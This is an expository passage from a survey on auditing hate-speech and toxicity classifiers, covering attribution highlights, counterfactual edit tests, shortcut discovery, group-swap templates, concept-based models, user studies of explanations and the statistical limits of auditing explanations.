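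Platforms have had the same argument. At a policy forum in January 2019, Facebook (2019) classed "men are trash" as dehumanising speech, which its rules banned, and discussed whether to treat attacks based on gender differently. Some of the outside experts it consulted supported the existing rule, some wanted more protection for women than for men, and others wanted less protection altogether. Many women's groups supported the existing rule because they feared a backlash against special protection. The working group recommended keeping the rule. Meta's current rules, *Hateful conduct*, still protect people from attacks based on sex but permit some cursing at a gender after a romantic break-up.

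Suppose a classifier flags "men are trash" and the highlight falls on "trash". Supporters of both definitions would probably agree that this word makes the sentence hostile, but they would still disagree about whether the classifier was right. No improvement in the attribution method would settle that disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach recommend separating such disputes about values from the question of whether an instrument follows a stated definition. Tests of the classifier can answer only the second question.

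By this standard, one strength of Ben-Misandry is that Nipu and colleagues fixed their definitions before generating any comments, and excluded feminist advocacy, reports of specific crimes by men, and criticism of patriarchy. A reader who rejects the definition can still test whether the classifier follows these exclusions. If it does, it may validly measure a concept that the reader thinks is mistaken, as Pita also allows.

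It is harder to tell whether a classifier has learned the concept when its training labels don't follow any one definition. In the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, Khurana and colleagues found one comment calling men trash that was labelled hateful and two that were not. The dataset's definition includes dominant groups, so an auditor can call the two non-hateful labels errors. Without a written definition, the auditor couldn't say which labels were wrong, and so couldn't say whether a classifier had learned the concept, only which comments it flags. Neutral sentences about custody avoid this problem, which is part of why they are useful, because they are harmless under every definition in the dispute.

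### What can be said for highlights

The calculation that moved the auditor from 50% to 49% is somewhat unfair to highlights, because it considered only one rival, and a rival chosen to produce the same highlight. An auditor usually has more possibilities in mind. The classifier might react to an emoji, to the length of the comment or to a stock phrase of GPT-4.1. Suppose the auditor begins with three equally likely hypotheses and then sees a highlight led by "custody" (the probabilities are again invented):

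| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of the highlight | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the concept | 33% | 0.90 | 46% |
| It detects relevant keywords | 33% | 0.95 | 49% |
| It reacts to an irrelevant artefact | 33% | 0.10 | 5% |

The concept has gained 13 points, all from the artefact. This is real evidence, and it may be the most important evidence for a developer who mainly fears artefacts. But it doesn't help to choose between the concept and the keywords. It also assumes that the method is reasonably faithful. Cardozo and colleagues found that explanations can contain information about a shortcut that people looking at them fail to see, so a reader may be too quick to rule the artefact out.

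Highlights from several sentences can provide more evidence than a single highlight. Under the word-list rule, "custody" also has a Shapley value of 1 in the neutral sentence, while under the joint rule its value there is 0. In this small example, the predictions already distinguish the two rules, so the scores add no information. But a longer neutral comment might contain friendly words that keep the prediction at "harmless" under either rule. A high score for "custody" would then reveal a tendency that the predicted label does not show, and that tendency could cause an error in another comment.

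For highlights to count as evidence, the auditor should write down which words would be sensible and which would not before seeing them. A reader who sees the highlight first can find a reason for almost any noun or verb in a ten-word comment about a custody dispute.

Highlights also make it easier to decide what to test. The Ben-Misandry corpus contains 4,063 different words, too many to write neutral sentences for each. For one prediction, SHAP narrowed the candidates to a few, with "custody" ranked highest, so neutral sentences about custody are the obvious place to start.

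## Testing for the concept by changing the text or scoring concepts

A neutral sentence about custody tests whether a classifier changes its verdict when the contempt is gone. An auditor can also keep the contempt and change the words, to see whether the verdict stays the same. The two invented classifiers from the custody example show why both tests are necessary. The word-list rule counts "custody" and "stop whining" separately, while the joint rule responds only when both are present. The table gives their verdicts, with the probability of "derailing" in brackets:

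| Text | Correct verdict | Word-list rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop whining about custody" | derailing | derailing (0.82) | derailing (0.82) |
| "stop whining about seeing your kids" | derailing | derailing (0.62) | harmless (0.38) |
| "let's talk about custody" | harmless | derailing (0.62) | harmless (0.38) |

The joint rule fails when the text expresses the same contempt in other words, and the word-list rule fails when the text no longer expresses contempt, so an auditor who tried only one kind of edit would pass one of the two faulty classifiers.

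### Two kinds of edit

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, put this requirement into formal terms. They studied "judges", language models that grade texts, but their definitions fit any classifier. Let J(x) be the verdict on text x, y*(x) the correct verdict, and T an edit. The edit is

- concept-preserving if y*(Tx) = y*(x)
- concept-changing if y*(Tx) ≠ y*(x)

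Two probabilities then describe the classifier:

S = P[ J(Tx) = J(x) ] for concept-preserving edits

R = P[ J(Tx) ≠ J(x) ] for concept-changing edits

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity, and a valid classifier needs both to be high. On the two edits in the table, the word-list rule has S = 1 and R = 0, and the joint rule has S = 0 and R = 1. A classifier that calls every text harmless also has S = 1 and R = 0. The average of S and R is 0.5 for all three, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting them separately. They also compare judges only at similar values of S, because moving a decision threshold can raise one number while lowering the other.

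The definition doesn't require the verdicts to be correct. A classifier that labels every hateful text harmless and every harmless text hateful has S = 1 and R = 1, since its verdicts change exactly when they should. The auditor must therefore also check that the verdicts on the original texts are correct.

Whether an edit preserves a concept depends on how the concept is defined, not on the size of the edit. Replacing "women" with "men" in a contemptuous sentence changes the correct label if the definition of hate speech excludes dominant groups, but not if it includes them. Chen and colleagues left these decisions to human annotators, whose agreement had to be at least 0.75. If a language model had made the decisions, the experiment would have tested language models against language model output.

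Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. A concept-preserving edit might change the tone of a claim, while a concept-changing one might extend a finding about one river basin to all basins. At a threshold where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the concept-preserving edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the concept-changing ones. They would have looked excellent on a test made up only of rewordings. The percentages may be quite different for hate speech, but they show that a judge can be stable when the concept is preserved and still miss most changes to it.

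### Finding patterns to test

An auditor also has to decide what to edit. In experiments with planted shortcuts the researchers already know, and a highlight can suggest candidates, but only for the comments the auditor has looked at. UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava developed, searches the training data instead:

1. GPT-4o, a large language model, reads training texts without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposes surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance depending on whether it contains "no", "not" or "never".
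2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, GPT-4o repairs it where necessary, and software removes near-duplicates.
3. The software runs the remaining patterns on 5,000 labelled training texts. A pattern survives if its odds ratio for some label is at least 1.5 and the association is statistically significant in 70% of the texts and again in the other 30%. The ten with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision go on to the next step.
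4. For each pattern, the software looks at texts that contain it but have a different label. The pattern stays only if the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often for these texts than for texts without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still fits.
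6. The classifier scores the original and the edited version of each text.

The last step measures

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

and tests whether its average over n texts differs from zero:

t = average Δp / (standard deviation of Δp / √n)

Because the test compares each text with its own edited version, differences between texts don't affect the result. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the probability drops by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level.

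They first applied UNMASK to MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They reduced GPT-4o's 625 proposals to ten patterns, of which BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. Shared words had the largest effect. When an edit left the two sentences with at most two words in common, the probability of "follows" dropped by 15 points, although the correct answer was the same.

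Neither model was judged to use the strongly correlated pattern of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no", but the test did not rule out its use. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that BERT was judged to use. The drop was not statistically significant because there were only 27 edited texts (t = −1.64). About 70 texts with the same average and spread would have been enough. Ravuru and Srivastava think the models do ignore the pattern, but they estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

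### Sentiment words and insults

On two collections of film reviews, UNMASK found patterns such as "terrible" for negative reviews and "superb" for positive ones. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them. Removing them while keeping the reviewer's opinion changed BERT's average predicted probability by less than one percentage point.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express what the label stands for. But a classifier could depend heavily on sentiment words and still produce this result. The edited review has to remain negative, so GPT-4o can replace "terrible" with another negative word. The review may also contain several others, especially if it is one of the longer reviews, which averaged 231 words. The finding therefore shows that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words, which is reassuring, but it reveals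 little about what BERT relies on instead.

On Civil Comments, all ten patterns had strong effects in both models. These are the average drops in BERT's probability of "toxic" for some of them:

| Pattern removed | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | 66.8 |
| Sexual orientation terms | 49.4 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | 48.5 |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 |
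| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 |
| Interjections | 24.3 |

The result for derogatory terms doesn't fit the explanation for the film reviews. "Idiot" expresses toxicity as directly as "terrible" expresses a bad opinion, yet removing such words had by far the largest effect. This may be because an edited comment can be much milder but still toxic. UNMASK can establish that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person must still decide whether the pattern is a shortcut, as "Muslim" usually is, or part of the intended concept, as "idiot" usually is.

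The drops also overstate the effect of individual patterns. If a comment contains both a religious keyword and an insult, GPT-4o removes both, and the whole drop counts towards each. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, all ten patterns except interjections still passed for BERT.

UNMASK's main advantage over simpler statistics is that it finds patterns nobody listed in advance. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by how strongly they were associated with the "toxic" label, the top ten were all insults, and none named any of the eight identity groups that Civil Comments records. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight, missing only men and women. An auditor who worked from the word ranking would have had no reason to test for false alarms about religion or race.

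They then retrained BERT's classification head on data balanced using these patterns. Accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that other researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. With another training method, the patterns did worse than the insult words, at 66.0% against 69.3%. In that comparison, UNMASK's patterns made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups but less accurate on toxic ones. Removing a shortcut can therefore reduce false alarms but cause the classifier to miss more abuse of the same groups.

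UNMASK can't find shortcuts such as topic, tone or writing style, because each pattern has to fit into a line of code. An edit can also change more than its target. One reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. Some of the other six had softened the sentence, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". All of UNMASK's edits are meant to preserve the concept, so it tests only invariance. A classifier that labelled every comment toxic with the same probability would use none of the patterns, even though it couldn't distinguish toxic comments from others.

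### The same sentence about different groups

HateCheck (2021) contains both kinds of edit. It sorts 3,728 short texts into 29 functional tests, each for one kind of expression, such as misspelled insults or hate speech quoted by people who oppose it. Wang and Song identified 600 pairs of related texts in which the correct label changes and 1,446 in which it stays the same. They also cite HateCheck's finding that fine-tuned BERT classifiers misclassified abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups.

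Nobody had fine-tuned the four prompted models in their November 2026 study on hate-speech labels, so its results don't carry over directly to fine-tuned classifiers. The test design does. It uses 421 HateCheck templates with identical wording for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each group g, Wang and Song calculated

excess error = average over templates of [ e_g − average e of the other six groups ]

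where e is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it names women, the excess for women is 1 on that template. If it also misses the sentence about one other group, the excess is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

Hy4 Preview had 8.3 percentage points of excess misses for women, despite a balanced accuracy above 0.95. DeepSeek Flash, which was equally accurate overall, had an excess of 4.4 points. GLM-5.3-Flash had an excess of 1.6 points, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had no clear excess. Hy4 missed the sentence "Women are just so sickening", but classified it as hateful when any other group replaced women.

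Comparing error rates across groups can mislead unless the wording is identical. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but on identical templates the excess was only 3.6 points. Most of the false alarms came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for some groups but not others. These false alarms affect people who use such words about themselves, but they don't show that naming Black people caused the errors.

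Wang and Song also asked each model for a reason. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but caught for at least one other group, its stated reason was that the sentence about women was personal or did not target a group. For the same sentence about another group, the stated reason was that group's protected status. Stated reasons may not reflect what the model computed, but these point to a specific error in applying the definition, which a score on the word "women" would not reveal.

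Supplying HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the excess to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. For some of these misses, the justification it generated was now that immigrants weren't on the list.

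Some of the swaps may not fully preserve the concept. "I really am just going to murder that woman" can be a threat against one person, because "woman" is the ordinary word for an adult female. "That trans person" mentions a characteristic the speaker didn't need to mention, so a reader could reasonably see more hostility to the group. This could explain part of the gap, since many of the missed sentences contain phrases such as "women like you", but it can't explain the classification of "Women are just so sickening", which plainly concerns women in general.

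Wang and Song also examined a common way of scoring edited texts, in which a pair counts as correct only if the model judges both the original and the edited version correctly. This score adds very little to ordinary accuracy, although it appears stricter. On film reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion, DeepSeek was right on 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions. If the errors were independent, it would get 0.955 × 0.920 = 87.9% of the pairs right, and it got 87.7%. The difference stayed within 0.8 points for every model and type of pair. It is more useful for an auditor to report which edits the classifier failed on.

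### The causal effect of a concept

Swapping a group's name is a simple edit. But many concepts have no single word to swap. A restaurant reviewer can express bad service in countless ways, and an auditor may want to know how much bad service affects the predicted rating, however the reviewer phrases it. Researchers define the causal effect of such a concept on one prediction as

effect = f(x with the concept changed) − f(x)

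where everything else about the situation stays the same. The average over many texts is the concept's overall effect.

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write altered versions of restaurant reviews, because nobody can observe the same dinner with both good and bad service. Starting from 2,299 real reviews, the writers changed what was said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and left the rest alone. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" could become a review with terrible lobster and the same decor and waiter. This produced 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one from one to five stars.

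These data allow a direct comparison between a fine-tuned BERT model and human readers. The table shows how many stars the rating rises when one aspect changes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT captured the real effects. BERT ranked the four aspects in the same order as people did, but it reacted considerably more strongly than they did to service and ambiance. A highlight on "rude" would have looked sensible whether BERT gave service the right weight or too much.

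They mainly wanted to find out whether explanation methods could predict such effects without the edited reviews. They measured the error as a cosine distance, which is 0 when the predicted effect points in the same direction as the measured one and about 1 when the two are unrelated. On BERT, random guesses scored 1.00, and so did TCAV, which measures how the output responds to movement along a concept's direction inside the model. ConceptSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for concepts instead of words, did slightly worse, at 1.11.

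A very simple method finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference between BERT's two outputs. It scored 0.61, and only one method did marginally better, at 0.59 (lower is better). The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV and ConceptSHAP because, unlike the simple method, they received no information about whether the aspect was changing for better or worse. Even so, an auditor with only their scores would have learned nothing about the direction of the effects.

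CEBaB covers short reviews and only four concepts. For *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built longer, more complicated texts and controlled every cause in them. They wrote equations for how concepts affect one another, such as how gender affects education and work experience in invented job applications. GPT-4o then turned each set of concept values into a text. To change a concept, they changed its value, recalculated everything that depended on it and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same fictional author and outline.

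They tested explanation methods on five models and three tasks: screening job applications, detecting diseases and predicting workplace violence against nurses. They measured each method's error, where 0 is perfect, and how often it correctly identified which of two changes had the greater effect. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Average error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
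| Matching with a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44–0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edits written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the model (disease task only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching means finding an existing text that has the changed concept but is otherwise similar. The best method measures similarity with an encoder fine-tuned for the same task as the model under study, but it still gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. In Toker and colleagues' examples, every method they examined missed at least one of the three concepts that mattered most overall.

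UNMASK depends on edits written by a language model, but the poor result for such edits doesn't undermine it, because *LIBERTy* tests something different. In *LIBERTy*, a change of gender also changes the applicant's likely education and experience, so an edit that leaves these alone gives the wrong total effect. The same edit is correct for an auditor who asks whether a classifier treats two equally qualified applicants differently. UNMASK measures the classifier's actual response to an edited text, so its main risk is an edit that changes something it shouldn't.

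### Explanations made of concepts

A reader who sees "custody" highlighted has to guess which concept it stands for. Some newer models put concepts directly into the explanation. In a concept bottleneck model, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it, one part of the network converts a text into a score c for each of several named concepts, and another part predicts the label from these scores alone. If the second part is linear, the logit is

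f = b + Σ w_k c_k

A misandry classifier might give a comment a score of 0.9 for "contempt for men", with a weight of 3, and a score of 1 for "mentions custody", with a weight of 0.2. With a bias of b = −1, the logit is 2.7 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.9. The concept "contempt for men" contributed exactly 2.7, so the step from concept scores to logit needs no attribution method or baseline.

A transformer calculated the 0.9 from the text, and it may have done so largely because the comment mentions custody. The auditor now has to ask whether the score named "contempt for men" measures that contempt, rather than whether the classifier learned it.

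Named concepts may also miss some of what the model uses, so some designs add a second channel for the rest. In their language model Steerling-8B, which has both named and unknown concepts, Madsen and colleagues track how much of each prediction passes through the named ones. An explanation that lists only the named concepts is less complete the more the prediction depended on anything else.

### Who names the concepts, and how anyone checks

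In the original design, people choose the concepts and label the training texts for each one. This gives each concept name a known meaning, but the work is expensive and the list may omit something important. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs automated both steps. Their system collected hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to apply them to over a trillion tokens.

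In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) name concepts only after training. They attach small modules to several layers of a transformer, and the modules learn concept scores from the task labels alone, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They then use a language model to propose a name for each concept from the phrases and texts that activate it most, and check whether this evidence supports the name. The resulting classifier was nearly as accurate as an ordinary one on toxicity, but less accurate on fine-grained emotions.

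Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a concept's name can sound convincing even when the evidence for it is weak. To test whether the classifier uses its concepts, they switch off those that most support a prediction and compare the effect with that of switching off the same number at random. This is better evidence than a plausible name, but they caution that it doesn't prove that each concept has one clear meaning.

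Suppose a concept named "insults a religion" responds to any mention of religion. Switching it off would lower the toxicity score of an anti-Muslim comment even though the name is wrong. To check the name, an auditor can make the two kinds of edit to the comment and measure the concept's score. If the name is right, the score should stay high when the comment insults the religion in different words and fall when the comment only mentions a mosque's opening hours.

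Naming a concept can also settle a disputed definition without anyone noticing. For example, a language model might give the name "hostility to men" to a concept that responds to criticism of patriarchy. An auditor who trusted the name would count that criticism as misandry, although the definitions behind Ben-Misandry expressly exclude it.

Sparse autoencoders extract concepts from a model that has no bottleneck. A transformer stores many kinds of information in the 768 numbers of each token vector, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning. The autoencoder translates the vector h into a much longer list z, in which only a few entries are active at a time, and then reconstructs the vector, ĥ, from this list. Training minimises

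‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Ω(z)

where Ω penalises having too many active entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that each entry, which researchers call a feature, stands for something a person can recognise.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) applies this to classifiers that read hospital discharge notes and predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. Its standard autoencoder has 8,192 features, of which 64 are active for each token. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly, describes the feature and classifies it as medically relevant or as an artefact, such as boilerplate text. Mu and Chen then subtract the artefacts from the classifier's internal vectors during fine-tuning.

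The language model also assigns medical codes to features, but it can choose only from codes returned by a search of the official list. This prevents invented codes, although a real code can still be wrong for the feature. The passages that a feature responds to most strongly may also show only part of what it detects. For example, a feature could respond most strongly to heart failure and more weakly to many other conditions, but its name would reflect only heart failure.

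### Whether the scores match measured effects

Even a correctly named feature can receive a misleading score. Mu and Chen score a feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the logit in the feature's direction and summing over all tokens. This is gradient times input, with features in place of words. On 30 notes, they compared these scores with the exact change in the logit when they removed a feature, and found an average rank correlation of 0.976.

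This agreement is impressive, and much better than the same method achieved for words in BERT. Removing one of many active features is probably a small enough change for the gradient to approximate its effect well. The agreement shows that the scores measure each feature's influence on this classifier, but not that the features are named correctly.

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed reported a far less favourable result in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained small classifiers on 32,768 features from GPT-2 to recognise positive and negative film reviews, then applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the classifiers. To measure a feature's real effect, they changed its activation inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

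Xie and Al-Moubayed found that, for the more flexible of their two classifiers, the three methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but much more weakly with the measured effects. SHAP's correlation was 0.28 with the size of the effects and −0.16 with their direction, and the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no substitute for an intervention.

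That conclusion is sound, but their figures probably make SHAP look worse than it is. SHAP explained the small classifier, while the intervention measured GPT-2's choice of words, and a feature can affect one and not the other. Mu and Chen, by contrast, compared scores and effects on the same output. The measurement was also imprecise. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a known sentiment to a neutral sentence, GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction only 70% of the time.

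They also compared scores for individual sentences with scores averaged over many sentences. Among features active in a given sentence, the individual scores predicted the direction of the effects better than the averages did, but not their size. The individual scores had seemed far better at predicting which features had large effects when inactive features were included, because many features with high averages were inactive in a given sentence, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. Averaging can hide a feature's direction for the same reason that it hid the effect of "hate" in "not hate".

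Their last test used edits with a known effect. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the attribution methods distinguished features that had changed from those that had not with an AUROC of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. When they deleted the only opinion word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52. The methods apparently detect the presence of a feature much better than its absence. Concept scores may therefore be least helpful when a user asks why a classifier did not flag an abusive comment.

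## What affected users, reviewers and outside auditors can do with explanations

Testing a classifier with edited texts means running it again, and most people who receive an explanation can't do that. Suppose a platform removes the comment "Muslims on our street are collecting for the food bank" and highlights "Muslims". What a reader can do with the highlight depends on what else they can see:

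| Reader | What they usually see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Person who wrote the comment | The comment, the removal notice and perhaps the highlight | Appeal and supply missing context |
| Moderator | Also the conversation, the platform's rules and the classifier's score | Restore the comment and report repeated errors |
| Auditor with query access | The output for any text they submit | Swap or delete words; compute occlusion, LIME or SHAP scores |
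| Auditor with the model's parameters | Also gradients and internal vectors | Use gradient methods and switch off parts of the model |
| Auditor with the training data | Also the labels the model learned from | Search for shortcuts and retrain the model |

The writer already knows that the comment is harmless. Based on the highlight, the writer could argue on appeal that the classifier reacted to the name of a religion. But the writer can only find out whether the comment would have stayed up with "Christians" instead by posting variants and risking further penalties.

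A moderator can decide whether a comment breaks the rules without knowing why the classifier flagged it. Highlighted tokens help if they save time or expose errors the moderator would otherwise miss, but they do harm if they make a wrong decision look well founded.

### Whether highlights help people judge a model

One way to test an explanation is to ask people to predict the model's output from it. Draws, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues did this in *Explainable Cross-Topic Stance Detection for Search Results* (2023), using classifiers that label a search result as against, neutral or in favour on topics such as school uniforms. They showed 291 people the titles and snippets of the same 20 search results, with the influential words either highlighted or listed in a bar chart. Participants guessed the model's label, which was wrong for ten of the results, so anyone who ignored the explanations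 and always gave the true stance would have scored 50%.

Each participant saw only one type of explanation, and one group saw words chosen at random:

| Source of the highlights | Model labels guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Random words | 45% |
| LIME on BERT or RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients on BERT, or the weights of two linear models | 58–68% |
| Integrated Gradients on RoBERTa, or Grad-CAM (another gradient method) on BERT or RoBERTa | 37–42% |

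The better explanations beat random words by 12 to 23 percentage points, while the others did no better than random. Integrated Gradients worked on BERT but not on RoBERTa, so a platform that replaces its model can't assume its moderators will still find the same method useful. Highlights and bar charts worked equally well.

Participants could hardly tell good explanations from bad ones. 74% agreed at least somewhat that the explanations had helped them understand the model. Draws and colleagues found no evidence that this view, or participants' confidence in their guesses, differed between the groups, even though one group had seen random words. Participants who guessed better found their explanations slightly more helpful (correlation 0.20). A platform will therefore learn little by asking its moderators whether highlights help, and would learn more by showing some of them random highlights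 and comparing the two groups' decisions.

The experiment may have underestimated some methods. BERT and RoBERTa read up to 512 tokens of each document, but participants saw highlights only in the title and snippet. Draws and colleagues also left out all negative scores. The task was easier than moderation in one respect, because participants had to guess the model's label but not decide whether it was wrong.

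*User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English* (Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid, 2026) compared three attribution techniques on a classifier that detects misogyny in posts mixing Hindi and English. Ten participants predicted the classifier's output, answered what-if questions about it and marked the words that justified their predictions. The study found Integrated Gradients more consistent and plausible. With ten participants, only a very large difference between techniques would be reliable, and highlights that seem plausible may not reflect how the classifier reached its output.

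Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, asked whether explanations improve people's own judgements. In their first experiment, 213 people judged whether eight claims about COVID-19 were true. The explanations were short paragraphs by GPT-4o. A content explanation discussed the wording of the claim, such as emotional language, and a social explanation discussed the speaker's record and the setting. Some participants saw both kinds, which either agreed or contradicted each other:

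| Explanation | Claims judged correctly | Perceived usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – |
| Content only | 73% | 4.4 |
| Social only | 71% | 4.6 |
| Both, in agreement | 85% | 5.7 |
| Both, in conflict | 61% | 4.8 |

People who saw conflicting explanations rated them more useful than people who saw a single explanation rated theirs, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw no explanation. As with the random highlights, whether people felt helped was a poor indicator of whether the explanations helped them.

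A second experiment, with 231 people, presented the two explanations one after the other and added political claims. When the explanations conflicted, participants judged 22% to 35% of the claims correctly, while people without explanations judged 48% of the COVID-19 claims and 56% of the political claims correctly. Gong and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, but it suggests that explanations can make people's judgements worse.

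The gains in accuracy don't necessarily mean that people understood the explanations. Gong and colleagues left out the system's final verdict so that people would weigh the explanations themselves, but each paragraph still argued that the claim was true or false. People could have become more accurate just by following good advice, without understanding the reasons. The paragraphs also didn't describe what any fine-tuned classifier had based its decision on. A moderator who reads a persuasive paragraph defending a wrong removal might well judge the comment less accurately than one who reads only the comment.

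Explanations don't always increase trust. In the image experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps made people more hesitant about a defective classifier. There is no test of whether highlights lead professional moderators to reverse more of a classifier's wrong removals without also restoring more abuse. Draws and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both recruited participants online, and neither team measured this.

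### When the explainer has something to lose

A developer debugging a classifier wants an accurate explanation, but a platform that has to justify a removal may prefer one that the user can't dispute. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call debugging a cooperative context and this kind of dispute an adversarial one. They argue that explanations computed after a decision can be useful in cooperative contexts but are pointless or harmful in adversarial ones.

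They argue that an explanation can help someone contest a decision only if it is true. But there is no single correct way to divide credit among a complicated model's inputs, as the scores of −1 and +0.5 for "hate" illustrated. The provider, having already chosen one of many possible models with similar accuracy, therefore has to choose an attribution method, its settings and often a set of reference cases. Each of these choices can change the explanation, and the recipient has no standard for calling a reasonable choice wrong.

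Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves, using tables of personal or medical data:

- Four methods gave clearly different scores for the same prediction about one person's income.
- A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of diabetes cases, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- On a credit dataset, every applicant had more than 100 counterfactual explanations, each describing changes that would have reversed the decision.
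- SHAP scores for a tumour classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same kind of classifier trained on random labels.

In the earlier example, "immigrants are rats", SHAP highlights only "immigrants", while occlusion highlights both "immigrants" and "rats". If a platform removed this comment and was accused of penalising every mention of immigrants, it would prefer to publish the occlusion scores. If it were free to choose the method, it could do so without saying anything false. Providers can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

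The argument is strongest where the provider decides what to explain, and weaker where the recipient may ask a specific question. For example, a recipient could ask whether the food bank comment would have stayed up with "Christians" in place of "Muslims". That question has a definite answer for a given version of the classifier, and the platform can't change the answer by choosing another attribution method. Similarly, all of the hundred or more counterfactuals for a credit applicant are true, and the applicant's problem is that the bank picks which ones to mention.

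Bordt and colleagues draw a related conclusion, that outside examiners should ignore the provider's explanations. An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it, and an examiner with that access can also test directly for discrimination, for example by comparing error rates between groups on an independent dataset. In their view, the advice holds even if the examiner has the source code and training data. Code review could rule out some manipulation, but there would still be no correct explanation to compare with the published one.

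This goes slightly too far if it means that attribution is useless to an auditor. An auditor can use highlights to find words to test, as happened with "custody" in the misandry classifier. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. They object to relying on a party that has no reason to reveal its own mistakes. This objection applies less to highlights on a moderator's screen, because the platform and its moderators mostly both want the rules applied correctly.

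### How many cases it takes to check an explanation

People whose comments were removed might try to check a platform's explanations by pooling them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, analyse this situation mathematically. Their auditor receives n randomly drawn cases, each with the classifier's decision and an explanation, and can't submit others.

An auditor can treat the explanation of a case x as a region R around x and a simple rule g, which should give the same answers as the classifier f throughout R. With LIME, g is the linear model used to highlight tokens, and R contains texts similar to x. An explanation is bad if g and f give different answers on at least a share γ of the cases in R. The auditor wants to estimate the proportion of all explanations that are bad.

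The answer depends mainly on the locality λ, which is the probability that a random case falls into a given region, taken for the smallest region. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the following number of cases is enough:

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

Here ε₂ is the permitted error in the estimated proportion, and ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold γ. If γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1, the formula gives about 10 million cases when each region contains one case in a thousand, and about 10 billion when each contains one in a million.

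A cleverer auditor couldn't avoid this dependence on λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove a lower bound. For every auditing procedure there are a classifier and a set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time, unless n is at least

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small tolerances, the required number of cases therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The reason is that an auditor can judge a rule only from cases inside its region, and small regions rarely receive any.

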